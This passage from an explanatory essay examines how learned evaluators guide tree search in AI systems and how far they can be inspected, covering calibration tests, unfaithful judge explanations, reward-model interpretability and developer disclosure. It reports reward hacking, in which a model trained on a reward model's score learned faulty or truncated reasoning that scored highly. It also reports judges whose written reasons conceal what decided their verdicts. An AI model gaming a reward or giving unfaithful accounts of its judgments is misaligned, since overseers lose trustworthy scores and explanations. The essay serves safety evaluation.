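| Grade-school maths | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on grade-school maths, and it helped on the other two sets even though the small network had trained only on grade-school problems. But on those two sets, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer. This suggests the reward model was unreliable there, so a better one might gain less from the penalty.

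A stricter program could refuse whenever every answer looks too unfamiliar. SAFFRON-1's ban on tokens missing from its training data is a crude version of this idea. Such a rule could disadvantage people who ask about unusual subjects. Familiar text can also be harmful, because a generator that often gives harmful answers will make those answers look typical.

Developers can also improve the scorer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a game in which one model introduces errors into correct reasoning steps and the reward model learns to detect them. The Go results suggest that such training will work best against the kinds of error it has covered, and that developers should test the retrained scorer with newly trained attackers.

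### Selecting answers and training on them

All of these protections apply to a search that selects among answers and leaves the generator unchanged. If the scorer is faulty, the developer can replace it or switch the search off, and the generator will behave as before. Training the generator on the search results, however, builds the scorer's preferences into the generator's weights.

Many systems train a model on the results of tree search. Wang and colleagues explain that KataGo's network learns to imitate the moves its own tree search selects. The safety systems STAIR and PRISM teach a language model to prefer the steps that scored well in their search trees. Such training can improve a model, and it makes the language model safer even when no search is running.

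In the survivor example, suppose a developer trains the generator to imitate randomly chosen survivors, and it learns to do so exactly. The share of unsafe answers falls from 10% to 0.55%. But the remaining unsafe answers are all of the kind the safety scorer misses, so running it again would catch few of them. If the developer instead trains on the answer the evaluator scores highest out of 100 survivors, and the evaluator scores unsafe answers above safe ones, the unsafe share rises to 42.5%, and the safety scorer still misses those answers.

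Repeated rounds of search and training can make a very rare flaw common. Suppose one answer in a million contains a flaw that earns it the evaluator's highest score. In each round, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of every ten answers and trains the generator to imitate the ones kept. The flaw becomes roughly ten times as common in each of the first five rounds, when it reaches about 10% of answers, and it reaches 63% after the sixth. A single best-of-10 search on the original model would return a flawed answer only about once in 100,000 requests. Real training doesn't copy its examples perfectly, but the flaw still becomes more common.

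In a severe case, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning with a process reward model's score as its only reward. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the model earned scores above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. They attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to changes in style. With the Skywork reward model, it learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. With Qwen's reward model, it learned to write very little, leaving few errors for the reward model to find. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes other models that learned to add unnecessary correct steps or omit most of their steps, without getting more answers right.

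These experiments trained directly on the reward model's scores, not on pruned trees, but training on a pruned tree passes on the same preferences. It also changes what a later inspection can find. While the generator stays fixed, a reviewer can read the tree's rejected branches to see what the model was inclined to write. After training, the model may rarely produce text that the safety scorer would reject, either because the model has become safer or because the scorer now rates its harmful text as harmless. The trees would look much the same in both cases, so the developer needs human reviewers, or a scorer that was not used in the search or the training, to tell them apart.

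## Whether the functions that guide the search are inspected

The safety case for readable trees assumes that nothing important hides in the evaluator. A sceptic can argue against it in three steps.

1. The evaluator decides which nodes survive. It therefore also decides which nodes ever exist, because the program never extends a node it has dropped.
2. A learned evaluator returns a number and gives no reasons.
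3. A readable tree can therefore record a long series of choices whose grounds nobody has read. The opacity has moved from the generator to the evaluator.

The first premise holds for any search that prunes. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) ran a beam search that generated 64 candidates at each level and kept eight. Someone could read all 64, but the only recorded difference between the eighth candidate, which is kept, and the ninth, which is dropped, might be their scores, for example 0.71 and 0.70.

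Whether the second premise holds depends on the evaluator. An exact checker such as Lean's kernel isn't learned, and anyone can read its rule for rejecting a proof. A person still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant, because the kernel checks only the proof. Aristotle also uses a learned value function to guide its search for proofs, but a bad estimate there wastes time and can't make a false proof pass, because the kernel checks the result. A search for safe answers has no such check at the end, so it matters much more what its evaluator's scores are based on.

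That leaves a prompted judge that writes reasons, a process reward model, and a critic that takes the generator's *hidden states* (its internal activations) as input. People can inspect these evaluators in three ways. Behavioural tests compare an evaluator's scores with outcomes. If the evaluator writes reasons, a person can read them and test whether they explain the verdict. Internal analysis examines the calculation inside the network.

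### Comparing scores with outcomes

A process reward model outputs scores without explanations, but an auditor can still check whether the scores are accurate. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success, about 80% of the continuations from that node should reach the right answer. Park and colleagues tested this on mathematics by counting how many rollouts from each partial solution were correct. If only two of eight are correct, the estimated chance of success is 0.25, so a score of 0.8 is 0.55 too high.

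They mainly tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the Qwen family, which had scored highest among small open models on a standard benchmark. Its scores usually overestimated the chance of success. The table gives its *expected calibration error*, which the team computed by grouping partial solutions with similar scores, taking the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps. The "after" columns show the error after they retrained the model's final layer on measured success rates. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition.

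| Model that finishes the solution | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

On MATH-500, the reward model's original scores were off by nearly three times as much for the small Llama model as for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward model's input includes the problem and the partial solution but not which generator will finish it, so the reward model can't adjust its scores for a weak generator.

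The calibration error of 0.004 can be misleading because Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of AIME problems. A scorer that gave every partial solution a score of 0.004 would have almost no calibration error but would be useless for choosing between branches. Park and colleagues warn about this weakness in the measure. An auditor therefore also has to check that better branches get higher scores.

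Some pruning rules don't need calibrated scores. A beam search that keeps the eight highest-scoring nodes uses only their order, so it would make the same choices if every score were too high by the same amount. Calibration matters when a rule uses a fixed threshold. If a program cuts every node with a predicted risk of harm above 0.10, but its safety scorer always reports a third of the true risk, the program keeps nodes with a true risk of up to 0.30, even though the scorer ranks nodes perfectly.

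Park and colleagues show how much an inflated score can cost when a program acts on its size. Their program uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

With C = 0.99, this is 44 attempts for p = 0.1 but only two for p = 0.9. On MATH-500, the original reward model overestimated the chance of success so much that the program sampled barely more than one solution per problem out of a possible 64. A reader could not have learned why the search stopped so soon from the text of the solutions. For Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 22.8%, about the same as without search, while ordinary best-of-64 reached 47.6%. With the recalibrated scores, the program sampled about 41 solutions per problem and reached 46.2%.

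*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) still describes leading process reward models as often poorly calibrated and optimistic. Its method uses the reward model's hidden states to estimate a range of possible success rates for each partial solution, so a program can act on the low end of the range. The method substantially improves calibration when the reward model already ranks solutions reliably.

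Calibration can also fail to carry over to new material. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose probabilities had been adjusted on answers of mixed difficulty. On hard problems, it still ranked answers well, with an 89% chance of scoring a random right answer above a random wrong one. But it was overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 when 17% were correct. On the full training set, it had been slightly underconfident. An audit on easy material would have missed the overconfidence and might have led to a correction in the wrong direction.

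Rollouts are also a noisy standard. Sun, Li and colleagues point out in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that developers can run only a limited number of rollouts per step, which introduces estimation error. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight rollouts has a 29% chance of being off by at least 25 percentage points. Rare harm is much harder to measure. A node that leads to harm in 2% of completions has a 72% chance of producing 16 harmless rollouts in a row. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 rollouts from that node, all harmless.

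A behavioural test also covers only the kinds of text in its sample. KataGo's value estimates would have looked excellent in any test on ordinary games, which hardly ever contain the circular groups that defeated it.

### Reasons that a judge writes

The second premise seems not to apply to a prompted judge, because the judge can write out its reasoning, as GPT-4 does in *Tree of Thoughts*. Developers also train models, called *generative reward models* or generative verifiers, to write an explanation and then a verdict, typically on which of two answers is better.

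A judge's explanation can be unsound even when its verdict is right. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a judge comparing two replies to a user who froze during a presentation and feels terrible. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply uses a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues call this *spurious correctness* and measure it as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences.

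| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B, a specialised reward model | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Lai and colleagues trained the same small model by reinforcement learning in separate runs with two almost equally accurate judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed in quality while the other kept improving. Reading the judges' reasons would have given some warning of this, unlike comparing their accuracy. Two judges can't establish a general rule, though, since they differ in other ways too.

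Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both verdict and reasons were right lowered this share to 29.2% and raised accuracy to 76.3%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing, and decided which reasons matched them. The trained judge may partly have learned to explain its verdicts as Gemini would. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the lowest share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons of any judge, at 5.6%.

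A study from Alibaba's Qwen team, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead compared models' reasons with those of human experts. The researchers split the experts' written judgments into separate points and counted how many each model recovered. In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips within a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked the better answer. o3's explanation correctly stated that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini's explanation cited the better answer's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" label, and recovered none of the experts' four points.

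The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, which let each model list only five reasons, while the experts sometimes gave seven. A model may also have good reasons that the experts didn't write down. The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but it measures a mismatch with human reasons and provides no evidence that any model meant to deceive.

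A judge can also give a sound reason that had no influence on its verdict. To test this, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) added irrelevant labels to pairs of answers. When the labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned the dates and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

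*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of six judges, found the same pattern with most models. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 percentage points when the dates were swapped, and it never mentioned the dates. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations of factual answers, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

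The format of these tests probably made the explanations less faithful. The prompt in *The Silent Judge* requires the chosen answer before the reason. A language model writes in order, so the explanation couldn't have affected the verdict. A judge that reasons first might do better, and the models in both studies are now old. Still, a search program that requests a score followed by a short justification has the same flaw, which its developer can fix by reversing the order.

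Tapwal (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, proposes that a judge commit to its evidence before it scores anything, and rank the answers last. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a model whose attention is restricted so that information from the problem can reach the verdict only through the written rationale. The paper also sets out increasingly demanding tests. The easiest checks whether the verdict can be predicted from the model's internal state while it writes the rationale. Harder ones check whether the verdict changes with the rationale and whether the rationale causes it.

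Such a restriction would make the verdict depend on the text, but the text might still not show why the judge wrote it. A judge that favours recent answers could write that the newer one is "clearer" and then base its verdict on that sentence. To catch this, a developer has to read the reasons and also vary irrelevant details. In a search tree, these details might include a node's position in the list or its parent's score.

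Averaging also makes the reasons for a score harder to inspect in practice. Koh and colleagues' web agent averages 20 verdicts for each page. If each verdict came with a paragraph of reasons, an inspector would have 20 paragraphs, some of them contradictory, for a single score. People can read and test what a prompted judge writes, so "uninspected" is too strong a word for it, but its explanation isn't a reliable record of why it cut a branch.

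### Inside a reward model

The third kind of inspection looks for the grounds of a score in the network itself. A typical reward model is a language model with its last stage replaced. The original stage gives a probability for every possible next token, and the new one, called the *reward head*, gives a single number:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers that the network has computed by the end of the text, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If h had only three entries, (2, −1, 3), with w = (0.5, 1, 0.2) and b = 0.1, the reward would be 1 − 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h and w each have 4,096 entries.

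This last step is simple enough to break down into parts. Each layer of the network has two components, and each adds something to h, so the reward is exactly the sum of the contributions from all the components, the input and the constant. Assigning parts of the reward to components in this way is called *attribution*.

Nadaf (2026, *reward-lens*) released an open-source library that does this and tested it on two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Both have 32 layers with two components each, or 64 components in total. In Skywork, the last three layers appeared to supply most of the reward. The second component of the final layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 198 of the 200 pairs of answers in each category Nadaf lists.

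But the score may not depend on a component that contributes a lot to it. Nadaf measured dependence with *activation patching*, which involved running the better of two answers through the model, replacing one component's output with its output for the worse answer, and recording how much the reward changed. On one pair of answers, the final-layer component contributed 5.60 points to the difference in reward, yet patching it had almost no effect. Patching the corresponding component in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network can make up for a change in a late layer, while everything downstream depends on the early layers.

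A *rank correlation* measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If attribution were a good guide to causes, the correlation between the two measures would be close to 1.

| Type of answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each figure comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact values mean little. But none of the six correlations is anywhere near 1, so the result is still a useful warning. A report that some component "accounts for" most of a safety score could be arithmetically correct and give a developer no information about what would happen if that component failed.

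*reward-lens* also looks for directions in the network that correspond to concepts. Pushing Skywork's internal state in the direction labelled "confidence" raised the reward, and so did pushing it in the direction labelled "hedging". Confident and hedged writing are roughly opposites, so the labels probably don't fully describe what the directions represent. In a separate behavioural test with only two pairs of answers, Skywork gave lower scores to the more confident versions.

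The library's biggest gap for tree search is that it can't yet attribute a process reward model's score to individual steps. It can run such a model on each step, but it doesn't detect where steps begin or track how quality builds up. The full patching analysis also takes about 30 minutes per pair on a high-end GPU. Comparing each of 640 nodes with one sibling would take about 320 hours, so a developer could use patching to investigate a few suspicious choices but not to monitor a search.

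### Reward models built for inspection

Another approach is to design the reward model so that its last step is readable, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did with a model called SARM in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rewrite a dense list of activations as a much longer list that is almost entirely zeros. Ideally, each entry, or *feature*, responds to one recognisable thing.

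SARM takes the activations from halfway through a Llama model, converts them to features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … 

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its learned weight. In the 8-billion-parameter version there are 65,536 features, but at most 192 can be active for any one text. GPT-4o then names each feature after reading passages that activate it. Feature 60427, for instance, covers ethical considerations such as privacy and responsible communication.

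SARM avoids part of the problem that Nadaf found. It computes the reward directly from its features, so setting one weight to zero removes exactly that feature's contribution. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights of safety-related features, scores on the targeted texts shifted substantially in the expected direction, while scores on other texts barely changed. They also report that SARM performed better than conventional reward models.

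The computation before the features is as opaque as in any other network, and a language model guessed the features' names. Feature 58353, "calculations and programming", has a positive weight. Its sample passages include ordinary advice about reusable code and two mathematical solutions that end in a boxed answer. The feature may reward sound technical work or text that merely looks technical, and an auditor would have to test it with polished but incorrect solutions to find out which. SARM also scores the text as a whole from its last token, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on preferences between finished answers. Its scores for unfinished nodes would therefore have the weakness that Rashid and colleagues identified.

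Process reward models have therefore been partly inspected. Researchers have run serious behavioural tests on their scores in mathematics, with worrying results. But the tools for examining the internals of reward models mostly apply to finished answers, and they don't yet explain why a search kept one unfinished step and dropped another.

### What researchers found in AlphaZero

Research has gone further on AlphaZero, whose network guides an actual tree search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) tested whether a simple formula could estimate concepts that chess players use, such as material and king safety, from the network's activations. This worked for many concepts, and the paper traced the layer and the stage of training at which each one appeared.

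In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players might not have. They searched for directions in the activations that separate lines of play the search preferred from lines it rejected. They kept the directions that were new compared with human games and that helped another network learn. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these directions, and all four did better afterwards on positions they hadn't seen. The rejected branches of the tree helped make the discovery possible, which is an advantage of storing them.

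These studies had resources that a safety audit would lack. Chess has an established vocabulary, existing programs that calculate many of its concepts exactly, and experts whose improvement a researcher can measure. Nobody has a similar program for "manipulative" or "useful to a poisoner". Finding a concept in the activations doesn't establish that the value estimate depends on it, which is the same gap Nadaf measured. Researchers found the blind spot in the Go program KataGo by training an adversary, not by studying KataGo's concepts.

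### Critics that read hidden states

Some evaluators, such as InferenceGuard's critic, don't take the text as input. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) builds another, a small network that takes the generator's hidden states as input and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. The paper proves that standard training recovers the true probability of a correct answer if the network can represent that probability, a condition that no one can confirm by reading the tree.

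Such a critic adds almost no computation, but it is the hardest of the four evaluators to inspect. Its output includes no written reasons, and its input is thousands of unlabeled numbers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to score reasoning token by token. An auditor can change a word in the input to a model like theirs and see directly how the score changes, whereas testing a hidden-state critic requires first running the generator on the changed text, and repeating the tests after any update to the generator.

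Behavioural testing suits this kind of critic well, however. The critic forecasts the results of one known generator, so a developer can always sample more results and compare them with the forecasts. *TPPO* (2026) describes such a comparison for critics used in reinforcement learning. The method samples continuations at several points along a response, estimates the value at each, and calculates how the value changes from one point to the next. Those changes matter in a search because the program has to tell a good step from a bad one. The method doesn't establish how the value changed at each token between two points, so the points need to be as close together as the nodes in the tree.

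### What developers disclose

Large developers have used learned scorers to produce some of their best published results, but have disclosed little about the scorers. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of its o1 model, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, reports that the model solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME with one sample each, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when "a learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 samples. The 93% result used both a different selection rule and many more samples, so it doesn't isolate the scorer's contribution. The announcement doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the scorer or what mistakes it makes.

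Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a similar procedure for repairing software. The program samples several attempts, discards those that break the project's existing tests, and uses a scoring model to pick from the rest. This raised the success rate from 63.7% to 70.3% on 489 tasks. Anyone can inspect the tests, but the announcement gives no details of the scoring model.

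Both examples select among finished answers, and both are more than a year old. As Nadaf notes, outsiders can't use tools that need a model's weights to analyse the reward models that leading laboratories keep private. A developer could allow some scrutiny without releasing those weights by publishing calibration results like those Park and colleagues report, broken down by generator and difficulty, and by letting outside testers submit pairs of texts to the scorer.
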